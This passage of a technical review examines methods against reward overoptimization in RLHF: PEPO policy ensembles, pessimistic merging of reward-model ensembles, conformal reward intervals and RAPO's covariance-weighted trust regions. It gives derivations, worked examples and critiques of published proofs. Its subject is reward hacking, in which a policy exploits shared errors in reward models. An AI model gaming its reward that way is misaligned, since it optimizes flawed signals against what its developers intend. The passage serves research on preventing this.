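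So a language model can benefit from PEPO only by generalizing across prompts and texts, which the theorem does not cover. Ensemble members trained on different prompts may still disagree about a new response when the data contain little information about it. This is plausible, but it is an empirical assumption about neural networks that the tabular proof does not support.

### Sampling one token at a time

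Rejection sampling also becomes impractical for long texts. Two ensemble members that differ only slightly at each token can still assign most of their probability to different texts. If their next-token distributions are p and q, and √(pq) summed over all possible next tokens is 0.99 at every step, at most 0.7% of 500-token draws will be accepted. In practice, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and the sampler reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Evaluating one 8B model took about 80 hours on an A100 processor.

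For most large experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore apply the minimum at each token. They take the lowest probability any member gives each possible next token, rescale these values to sum to one, and sample. This cuts the evaluation time to about 1.25 hours. They argue that this method is even more pessimistic, because the sum of the lowest values at each token can never exceed the lowest total. Their Lemma B.1 bounds the gap by √C* times the root mean square error of the token-level estimate, but does not show that this error shrinks with more data.

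The lemma also treats the token-level policy as the best one for its pessimistic reward, which is not true in general. Suppose two members each begin a response with A or B with equal probability. After A, they agree on how to continue. After B, there are two possible continuations, and each member gives 99% probability to a different one. Taking the minimum over whole responses gives a policy that starts with B only 2% of the time, because each response beginning with B gets a low score from one of the members. The token-level policy starts with B half the time, because the members agree on the first token and rescaling after B removes the effect of their disagreement there.

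### Experiments

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, they measured how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model preferred the trained policy's answers over the initial model's. The table gives each method's best result, with standard errors.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |
| Chi-squared | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 82.8% ± 1.3 |
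| DPO plus imitation | 69.7% ± 1.6 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |
| DPO | 69.3% ± 1.6 | 85.3% ± 1.3 |

PEPO performs best on both models. Its lead on Llama is much larger than the noise, but on Mistral it is only 1.9 points ahead of plain DPO, about one standard error of the difference.

PEPO also did better than DPO over long training. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply on all four models tested, including one with 34 billion parameters, while PEPO's stayed higher with two, three or four members. This matters because the usual rule of stopping at the lowest validation loss did not pick the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate. Part of the difference comes from the number of training steps, though. With four members, each one takes only a quarter of DPO's steps per pass, so it should also take more passes to overoptimize.

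Whether pessimism explains the gains is less clear. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the token-level minimum reached 67.8% after one pass. A milder rule, which scores each response by the members' average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations, reached 72.7%. The theory would require subtracting √(L − 1) standard deviations, because the lowest member can lie that far below the average. Since the milder rule is close to plain averaging, much of the benefit may come from averaging out the members' random errors. However, the two rules differ in more than their degree of pessimism, because the milder one also scores whole responses instead of tokens.

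A synthetic test isolates the effect of the data source. It has three responses with mean rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data. When the reference policy has these same probabilities, PEPO and the chi-squared method both beat DPO. Barla and colleagues then kept the data but used a reference policy that gives the third response 99.95% of the time and the best one 0.025%. PEPO still found the best response, but the chi-squared method failed because it limits probability ratios. At β = 0.001, the value in this test, it would give the best response only about 12% of the time even if the mean rewards were known exactly. The mismatch is extreme, so the test shows how the failure arises but doesn't measure its size on real datasets. For language models, Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead to narrow when the reference policy generates the responses.

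PEPO also has a practical drawback. It produces a sampling rule over several ensemble members rather than a single trained model, so developers cannot use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

### Guarantees beyond finite tables

Barla and colleagues describe PEPO as the first DPO-like method that provably avoids overoptimization without knowledge of the data distribution, and they leave its extension beyond the tabular setting open. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as knowledge of the distribution, because RPO can take its baseline from the dataset's preferred responses even if nobody can compute their probabilities.

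Rashidinejad and Tian had also proved a guarantee for general function classes without assuming that the data come from the initial model. Their method, POWER, uses the same kind of game against an adversarial reward as RPO, but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, −Σ w(a)π(a | x) log π(a | x), where w(a) is a positive weight chosen for each response a. The reference policy does not appear in this term, so the term does not penalize a policy for moving away from the reference towards well-covered responses. As with RPO, reducing the game to a simple training loss requires regularity conditions on the reward class.

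*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) handles general policy classes differently. It fits a first policy to some of the comparisons and uses others to calibrate which outcomes of a new comparison are plausible. The final policy then maximizes its worst-case likelihood over the reward differences consistent with those outcomes, on further response pairs that need no human labels. The bound does not require the reference policy to have written the responses, but its coverage number is the worst value over the whole policy class, so it does not tolerate gaps in the data the way a single-policy guarantee does.

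Calibration also limits how strong a preference the method can learn. With error levels of 30% for the reward differences and 5% for the outcomes, the training target for a clear comparison is 1 − 0.05/0.30, or 83%, even if raters would agree 99% of the time. When both outcomes are plausible, the target is 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist no matter how many unlabeled pairs the developer adds, as long as the calibration sample and the error levels stay fixed.

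## Lowering the reward where reward models disagree

PEPO combines several policies, but developers more often train several reward models, merge their scores into one reward and run ordinary RLHF on it. The merged reward can be lower than the average score where the models disagree. A 2026 derivation shows that the usual merging rules are versions of one worst-case formula. This formula protects true reward only if the models disagree more where their errors are larger, and experiments suggest that they often do not.

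### Three ways to merge the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for a response that k members score as r₁, …, r_k:

- the mean, μ
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λs², where s² is the variance of the k scores

The mean averages out independent errors but is not pessimistic. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2 points, and training can exploit that. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it needs no tuning. However, a single member that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low reward. The variance rule penalizes disagreement less abruptly, but it requires choosing λ.

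*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labeled the comparisons, 25% of the labels were flipped, and five reward models with 44 million parameters each were trained on the result. In selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses, using the mean of the five rewards led to overoptimization, while using their minimum, or their mean minus a variance penalty, did not. Ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The paper also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty still allowed some overoptimization, but a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

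Comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the reward, so each member may add its own constant to every response to a prompt. These constants do not change which response has the highest mean, but they can spoil both pessimistic rules. For example, if one member scores everything 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that member's score. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that keeps each member's scores centered near zero, and says that practitioners often overlook this step.

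### An adversary who pays to change the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score probability 1/k. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β KL(Q ‖ p). The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

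r̃ = min_Q {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)}.

The solution takes the same steps as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the braces into β times the average, under Q, of log[Q/(p exp(−r/β))]. Dividing that denominator by its sum, E_p[exp(−r/β)], gives a proper distribution Q*, and the braces become

β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero at Q = Q*. Therefore

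r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

All three rules follow from this expression:

- As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive, and r̃ approaches the mean.
- As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. For any β, r̃ is at most β log k above it.
- If p is Gaussian with variance σ², then r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) exactly, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

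For other distributions, the Gaussian formula gives the first two terms of the series μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …, where κ₃ is the third central moment, a measure of skew.

People in finance have long used the same expression, which they call the "entropic risk measure." *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) applied it to uncertainty about the environment in reinforcement learning.

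Putting r̃ into the formula for the best policy gives π ∝ π_ref / E_p[exp(−r/β)]. A policy trained on member i's reward alone would give a response the weight π_ref exp(r_i/β), before rescaling. The robust policy uses the harmonic mean of these k weights. Averaging the rewards gives the geometric mean of the weights, and taking the minimum reward gives the smallest weight. The harmonic mean always lies between these two.

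### Eight members against two

Suppose eight of ten members score a response 5 and two score it 1. The mean is 4.2 and the population variance is 2.56. At β = 1, the average of exp(−r/β) is 0.8e^(−5) + 0.2e^(−1) ≈ 0.079, and its negative logarithm is 2.54.

| β | Adversary's probability on the low score | Exact r̃ | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 4.06 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 93% | 2.54 | 2.92 |
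| 0.25 | over 99.99% | 1.40 | −0.92 |

The Gaussian formula is accurate when β is large. Below β = 0.4 it gives less than 1, the lowest score from any member, which no reweighting of the members' scores could produce. Adding more terms of the series does not help, because for this ensemble the series diverges at any β below about 1.16. At β = 1, where the exact value is 2.54, the third term changes the estimate from 2.92 to 1.90, and the fourth changes it to 1.83.

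Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the average of an exponential, and the direct estimate of r̃ is too high on average. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. In a small ensemble, there may also be no member that gives the low score. If each member independently had a 20% chance of giving it, all five members would score the response 5 in 33% of cases, and every rule would return 5.

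The derivation sets λ from β, which RLHF already uses, but the resulting penalty can be very large. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. For their PPO runs at β = 0.01, the formula would set λ to 50. The exact expression is hardly milder, because with five ensemble members and β = 0.01 it exceeds the minimum reward by at most 0.016. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the policy's for simplicity and say that the two can differ. Separating them gives a more moderate rule but brings back a parameter to tune.

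### A Bayesian reading reverses the sign

The same distribution p can also lead to a reward above the mean. Suppose that a response with reward r "succeeds" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the largest is zero. Before any success, responses follow the reference policy. Averaging over p gives a success probability of E_p[exp(r/β)], and by Bayes' rule the distribution of successful responses is π ∝ π_ref E_p[exp(r/β)]. The effective reward is then

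β log E_p[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean. For the eight-against-two ensemble it is 4.78 at β = 1, compared with 2.54 for the pessimistic version. Uncertainty raises the reward because learning that a response succeeded makes it more likely that its reward was high. A response with an uncertain reward therefore gets credit for the chance that it is excellent.

Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that definition of success. Maximizing expected reward would justify neither a penalty nor a bonus for uncertainty. A policy's expected reward is linear in r, so if p were an accurate belief about the true reward, only its mean would matter. Pessimism needs another reason, such as distrusting p or caring more about bad outcomes than good ones.

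### From an identity to a bound on true reward

Hahami and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF with the reward r̃ exactly solves the robust problem for any distribution p the developer supplies. The proof does not involve the true reward r*, so the result implies nothing about the suboptimality gap or the degradation risk.

A bound would need an assumption that connects p to r*. The simplest is that the true reward is a random draw from p. Markov's inequality then gives

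P(r* ≤ r̃ − t) ≤ exp(−t/β),

so the true reward would fall more than 3β below the effective reward at most 5% of the time. An ensemble gives little reason to believe this assumption. The adversary can only reweight scores that members have already given, so r̃ never falls below the lowest of them. If the true reward in the example were 0, the exact formula would overrate the response at every β.

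The way developers build ensembles makes shared errors likely. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same comparisons, because training on less data gave worse reward models, and varied only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The spread in the members' rewards then reflects randomness in training, but the members share any error that comes from having too few comparisons.

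In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, a single unlucky comparison makes greedy optimization choose a bad response about 27% of the time. The reward is linear and the loss has one minimum, so ensemble members trained to convergence on the same data would be identical. Their spread would be zero, and all three rules would reduce to greedy optimization. Resampling the data for each member would not supply the missing evidence, since a member could only repeat or omit that one comparison.

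Disagreement between members understates their error even when their errors are only partly correlated. If each member's error has variance σ² and the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, the variance between members averages 0.1σ². Averaging many members still leaves an error variance of 0.9σ², nine times the variance between members. A larger penalty weight λ could correct for this if the ratio were the same for every response, but training moves the policy towards responses that the members score similarly but wrongly.

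### Measured calibration and shared errors

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found early evidence of this problem in an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members correlated only weakly with its error, even though each member was trained on a different resample of the data. The paper suggests this may be because all the members were fine-tuned from the same language model.

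*RewardUQ* is more recent and reports more favorable results. It compares ensembles of small networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, random dropout and a Bayesian last layer on RewardBench. The predicted chance that one response beats another differed from the observed rate by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the upper and lower bounds on that chance was below 0.01. However, this error counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed rate, so a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. RewardBench is also a fixed benchmark, whereas RLHF needs calibration on the responses that a policy produces while it is optimized against the reward model.

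Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, measured the spread of scores in an ensemble of five reward models on ordinary chat, mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The spread was nearly the same on all of them, although there was little reason to expect the reward models to be equally reliable on each. The paper also trained policies with each rule and measured their win rates against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

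| Reward used in training | Training steps to best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the best result. Coste and colleagues had found a much larger benefit using a simulated true reward.

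Shared errors could explain this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because some errors appear in every member. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which fits the idea that a common base model is one source of these errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also supports this idea, since members built on one base model would inherit the same biases. Writing style may be another source of shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a response resembles the output of particular language models. Members trained on the same machine-written responses could easily learn the same preference.

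*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean reward converges to the policy for the members' expected reward. If the members are unbiased, this is the policy for the true reward, and averaging provably reduces reward hacking. If they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased reward.

### Conformal intervals

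Conformal prediction checks uncertainty estimates against held-out human ratings and widens them until they cover a chosen share of the errors, so it doesn't need ensemble members to disagree for the right reasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a single reward model. This requires numerical ratings, because a comparison shows only which of two rewards is higher.

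The reward model predicts quantiles of the rating a response will receive, which divide the scale into K intervals of equal probability. For each response, let J_m be the narrowest block of m neighboring intervals. A held-out response's score is the smallest m for which J_m contains its actual rating. To cover a share 1 − α of new ratings, the method sets m̂ to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n held-out scores. With 1,000 held-out responses and α = 10%, that is the 901st smallest. The interval for a new response is its J_m̂.

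By the first theorem, this interval contains the new rating with probability at least 1 − α if the held-out responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new response's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most m̂ with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires no assumption about the reward model's accuracy.

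The proof has a gap, though, because it assumes that each block contains all the smaller ones, which the theorem does not list as a condition. This assumption can fail. If four intervals have widths 1, 5, 2 and 2, J₁ is the first interval and J₂ consists of the last two, so a rating in the first interval has a score of 1 but lies outside J₂. Using the union of all blocks up to m̂ would repair the proof.

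Even then, the coverage is an average over responses. A 90% interval could always contain the rating for an easy 90% of responses and never contain it for the rest. A second theorem guarantees approximately correct coverage for nearly every individual response, but only in the limit of unlimited data. It also assumes that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that the distribution of each response's ratings has a single peak.

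RLHF violates exchangeability because the held-out responses come from a fixed dataset, while the new ones come from a policy that changes during training. For a policy chosen without using the held-out data, the chance of a miss is at most α times the policy's concentrability C^π. For best-of-16 sampling from the policy that wrote the held-out responses, C^π can reach 16, so an interval with a 5% error rate might miss 80% of the time. This bound does not cover a policy trained on the intervals, because that policy depends on the held-out data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable, and leave recalibration during training to future work.

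The intervals are also for individual ratings, whereas pessimism is meant to cover error in the estimated average rating. A response that divides raters therefore gets a wide interval even if its average rating is known exactly, and more data will not narrow it.

Pan and colleagues use the interval widths in GRPO, a training algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. They multiply each response's deviation from that average by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for wider intervals. Like the method of Banerjee and colleagues, which divides by the variance, this shrinks the reward signal instead of subtracting a penalty. An uncertain response with a below-average score is therefore discouraged less, whereas a pessimistic method would discourage it more.

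In their own illustration, a verbose answer wrongly scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9, which puts a good answer that scores 8 below average. The correction reduces the verbose answer's influence but keeps the same average, so training still discourages the good answer. Their main experiments compare how well methods predict ratings on the half of the test responses each method is most confident about. Their method came first on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, it explained 79% of the variance, against 77% for the next best method. They leave broader tests of the policies it produces to future work.

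### What related methods prove

Probabilistic reward models learn a distribution over rewards without an ensemble. Sun and colleagues give each response a Gaussian reward with its own mean and variance. The difference between two rewards is also Gaussian, so the probability that the first response is preferred is the average of σ(z) over a Gaussian z with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². They derive this likelihood and train on it, but prove nothing about the resulting policy.

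A single win rate does not determine both the mean and the variance of the reward difference. A mean difference of 1 with no variance gives a 73% chance of winning, and so does a mean difference of 2 with a variance of about 7.6. Whether the learned variance reflects ignorance or disagreement therefore depends on how the network generalizes. Its estimated uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar kinds of text described above than on chat.

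They penalize the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than the variance directly. Two distributions with variance 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means differ by 4. The penalty is therefore smaller for responses with extreme scores, including any that the model badly overrates. The win rates in the table are encouraging, but this penalty has no worst-case justification. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines reward distributions with an ensemble, measures uncertainty as the largest disagreement between members, and discards or penalizes responses with high uncertainty.

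In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) maximize a weighted sum of one nominal reward and the minimum over five reward heads. After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.4% higher than with standard RLHF when the nominal reward had a weight of 0.4, and 2.0% higher when it had a weight of 0.6. Their only lemma states that a constant reward produces no policy gradient. They use it to argue that if a reward model is no better than random, the minimum does less harm than a single score because it varies less. But the same argument favors plain averaging, because the mean varies even less. For five independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is 0.67 for the minimum and 0.45 for the mean.

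Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, add prior beliefs about how often each response would beat an average one, which stops a few lucky wins from producing an extreme reward. They then train the policy to maximize its average result over the worst share of outcomes. They prove that the reward updates converge to the most probable rewards given the data and the prior, if such rewards exist. The theorem does not bound how far these rewards are from the true reward.

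Adversarial policy optimization comes closest to the guarantees for linear rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues let an adversary choose the reward model's last-layer weights from an ellipsoid around the estimate. They prove that the worst choice lowers the policy's reward, relative to that of reference responses, by b‖g‖_{M⁻¹}. Here g is the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses, b is the size of the ellipsoid, and M summarizes the features in the data. This is the elliptical penalty of the linear methods, with the reference responses as the baseline.

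They also prove that, as in the linear case, penalizing each response separately would be more pessimistic. Their penalty still does not give a proven lower bound on the true reward, because it leaves out a constant error term.

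## Limiting policy change by the covariance of the reward error

Ensemble methods lower a response's reward when reward models disagree about it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan instead use the disagreement to limit how far the policy may move. Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, described this as limiting movement in directions where the reward estimate is uncertain. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the current version of the work, proves that one such limit gives the lowest degradation risk among all small quadratic limits. The theorem does not fully cover RAPO, the training algorithm based on this limit.

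### Ten reward models trained alike

The work began with a measurement of how much reward models with the same configuration differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons merged from eight public datasets. They then froze the network, added nine output layers to the existing one, and trained all ten for another half pass through the data.

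They scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores for one response ranged from 3 to 14, and its mean was above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred 88% of the time. Since constant offsets between the models could explain some of this variance, they also measured the variance of the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses, which was also substantial.

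The ten models in the ensemble were only partly independent, because they could differ only in the starting weights of their last layer. They shared every other layer, and a single pass through the network produced all ten scores, so they saw the same comparisons in the same order. With the shared layers frozen, longer training should make the ten models more alike, so the measured variance mainly reflects how much of the random initialization remained after a short training run.

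Benchmark averages can hide such differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, trained reward models with five random seeds. Their overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but their score on the part that tests subtle preferences varied by 0.072.

### The theorem

List the rewards of all the responses in a vector. The theorem assumes that the estimated reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise,

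r̂ ~ N(r*, Σ).

The diagonal of Σ holds the error variance of each response, and the other entries hold the covariances between errors.

Let d = π − π_ref be the change in the policy. Its entries sum to zero, because any probability that one response gains, others must lose. The method picks the d that maximizes the estimated gain r̂ᵀd within a trust region, a limit on the size of the change:

dᵀMd ≤ ε.

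The matrix M determines how much each change in the policy counts toward the limit. If M is the identity matrix, changes to all responses count equally. For small changes, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is about half the sum of d²/π_ref, so the KL penalty also fits this form, with a diagonal M whose entries are 1/π_ref. If the reference policy is uniform, this is equivalent to using the identity matrix.

Theorem 4.3 states that if ε is small enough that no probability reaches zero, setting M = Σ minimizes degradation risk. The best M does not depend on the true reward r*, so a developer could choose it knowing only the error covariance.

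The proof begins by solving for the change. With 1 standing for a vector of ones, the best d is

d = t M⁻¹(r̂ − m1),

where the constant m makes the entries sum to zero and the positive number t stretches the step to the edge of the region. Apart from t, this is a symmetric matrix P times r̂. The true gain is therefore

r*ᵀd = t uᵀr̂, with u = Pr*.

The vector u is the direction the policy would take if the estimates were exact. Since t is positive, the policy fails to improve exactly when uᵀr̂ ≤ 0. That quantity is Gaussian with mean uᵀr* and variance uᵀΣu, so

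degradation risk = Φ(−uᵀr*/√(uᵀΣu)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

It remains to find the largest possible ratio. The entries of u sum to zero, so subtracting a constant m from every true reward leaves uᵀr* unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

uᵀr* ≤ √(uᵀΣu) × S, where S = √((r* − m1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r* − m1)).

For any trust region, the ratio is at most S, so the risk is at least Φ(−S). The ratio equals S when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹(r* − m1), with m chosen so that the entries of u sum to zero. Setting M = Σ produces this direction.

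Geometrically, if we rescale the space so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, the ratio becomes S cos θ, where θ is the angle between the policy's direction and the direction of the true rewards. S measures how large the true reward differences are relative to the noise. The trust region affects only θ, and weighting the region by Σ makes θ zero.

### Three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses with equal probability. The reward model knows little about the worst one.

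| Response | True reward | Error variance | u, unweighted region | u, covariance region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.18 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.91 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.09 |

The unweighted region moves probability from A to C. That would be ideal with exact rewards, but the noise in A's estimate often reverses the direction. The ratio is 0.5/1.03 ≈ 0.49, which gives a risk of 31%. The covariance region takes probability mostly from B, because the estimates separate B from C much more reliably. Its ratio is 0.64/0.80 ≈ 0.80, which gives a risk of 21%. In the rescaled space, the unweighted direction is about 53 degrees from the best one.

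Even the best region fails about one time in five here, because S is 0.80. If all three errors were independent and had the same variance, the two regions would be the same and the method would have no advantage.

### From probabilities to network weights

Training a language model changes its parameters, and each parameter affects the probabilities of many responses, so training can't change each probability separately. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the policy changes by about GΔ, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the response probabilities. Each column of G sums to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one.

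The estimated gain is now (Gᵀr̂)ᵀΔ. The vector Gᵀr̂ is again Gaussian, centered on Gᵀr*, with covariance GᵀΣG. The same proof therefore applies with GᵀΣG as the best weighting, and the step becomes

Δ ∝ (GᵀΣG)⁻¹Gᵀr̂.

If the matrix has no inverse, the step must stay within the directions that affect the policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the Fisher information matrix, which has the same form but with 1/π_ref in place of the error covariance.

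Shared parameters can raise the minimum risk but cannot lower it, because they remove directions in which the policy could move. With a single parameter, the policy can move in only two directions. If that parameter shifts probability between A and C, the risk in the example is 31% under every trust region.

The matrix is also far too large to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

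### Errors that do not average to zero

The assumption that r̂ is centered on r* matters because the covariance region allows larger policy changes on responses with low variance. Suppose every trained reward model overrates B by 1, perhaps because B is longer. Repeated training would not reveal this error, since all the models share it.

| Bias in the reward model | Risk, unweighted region | Risk, covariance region |
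|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Overrates B by 1 | 31% | 63% |
| Overrates A by 1 | 50% | 28% |

In the second row, the covariance region does twice as badly as the region that ignores uncertainty. Because B's score has low variance, the method relies on it even though it is consistently wrong. The covariance region helps in the third row because the biased response's score also has high variance. Like the ensemble penalties, the method therefore depends on disagreement being higher where the reward model is biased.

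### An estimated covariance

Developers must also estimate Σ. An error in its overall scale, such as making every error variance ten times too small, does no harm because multiplying every entry by the same number doesn't change the direction of the policy update. This is an advantage over subtracting a variance penalty, where the same mistake changes the reward.

Errors in the relative variances do matter. If the estimate swapped the variances of A and C in the example, the risk would be 39%, higher than with no weighting. Ten reward models are also too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. The matrix computed from their scores has rank at most nine, so it has no inverse for ten or more responses.

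### Steps that are too large

The formula for d requires every probability to stay positive. For a uniform reference policy over k responses, the unweighted region guarantees this for every possible estimate only if the length of d is at most 1/√(k(k − 1)). If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a change of that length can raise the expected true reward by at most 1/√(k − 1), which is about 0.03 for 1,000 responses. A reference policy over whole texts gives some responses tiny probabilities, which restricts the region much further.

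Neural networks usually avoid probabilities of exactly zero, but a large parameter change makes the linear approximation inaccurate instead.

Beyond the allowed radius, the ordering of the methods can fail to hold, as it did in the bandit simulations of Banerjee and colleagues, where a policy chooses among a few options with noisy rewards. The three-response example shows why. If the regions are large enough to allow every policy, both methods choose the response with the highest estimate, so weighting by the covariance gives no advantage. Both then have a risk of 46%, which includes the cases where they choose B and only match the reference policy.

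### How often and by how much

Within the allowed radius, the risk does not depend on the length of the step. In the example, the covariance region has a 21% risk whether it raises true reward by 0.1 points or by 0.0001. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a useful improvement.

Degradation risk can also rank methods in the wrong order. A method that gains 0.01 in true reward in 95% of runs and loses 1 in the rest has a risk of 5%, but it lowers true reward by 0.04 on average. Another that gains 0.5 in 70% of runs and loses 0.01 in the rest has a risk of 30%, but it raises true reward by 0.35 on average.

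The Gaussian model rules out some of these cases. If a quadratic penalty on d replaces the trust region, the true gain is normally distributed. When the two methods are scaled to the same average gain, the standard deviation of the gain is 1.25 times that average with covariance weighting and 2.06 times without it. Lower risk then also means smaller expected losses. This result depends on the shape of the noise distribution, and heavy-tailed errors can undermine even the KL penalty.

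### The constraint missing from the 2025 proof

In the 2025 version, Banerjee and colleagues assumed independent errors and compared the covariance region only with the unweighted region. Their proof also left out the requirement that the entries of d sum to zero. The resulting change in the policy is proportional to Σ⁻¹r̂, so if every estimated reward is positive, every probability rises.

The omission makes the 2025 formulas greatly understate the risk for the three responses above. They give about 0.1% for the unweighted region and less than one in a million for the covariance region, but the correct values are 31% and 21%. The current theorem includes the constraint, allows correlated errors and covers every quadratic trust region.

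The same omission affected the 2025 policy formula,

π ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/(βσ²)),

where σ² is the error variance of each response. Adding a constant to every reward should not change the policy, but here it does, because the division turns one constant into a different bonus for each response. For small steps in the example, this policy has a risk of about 0.01%. After subtracting 3 from all three rewards, its risk is 96%. With positive rewards the formula favors responses with low variance, and with negative rewards it favors those with high variance. Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice.

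Banerjee and colleagues derived the formula from a KL penalty in which each response's term is multiplied by σ². The exact solution for that penalty subtracts a constant from the rewards before dividing, but it still has an unwanted preference for low variance. If two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, but variances of 4 and 0.25, the penalized objective is highest when the policy gives the second response 80% of the time, whatever the value of β. This happens because the weighted penalty is not a true divergence and can be negative.

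### RAPO

RAPO centers the estimated rewards first and then divides each by its variance, so it trains on

(r̂ − m)/σ².

With the usual KL penalty, the best policy for this reward is π ∝ π_ref exp((r̂ − m)/(βσ²)). A response with an uncertain reward has less influence on training, whether its estimate r̂ is above or below the center m.

The choice of center affects the policy. In the theorem's solution for independent errors, the center m is an average that weights each estimate by 1/σ², so a noisy estimate barely changes it. Suppose the reward model rates A at 4 instead of 1, an error of 1.5 standard deviations, and rates B and C correctly. The table shows the exact policies at β = 1.

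| Reward used in training | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 82% | 7% | 11% | 1.14 |
| Divided by variance, weighted center (m = 1.82) | 42% | 7% | 51% | 1.54 |
| Divided by variance, plain average (m = 2.5) | 90% | 1% | 8% | 1.09 |

The reference policy scores 1.5, and training with the weighted center improves on it slightly despite the error. With the plain average, A's inflated estimate raises the center above the other two estimates, and dividing by their small variances then penalizes them heavily. For small steps, the risk over all possible errors is 21% with the weighted center and 26% with the plain average.

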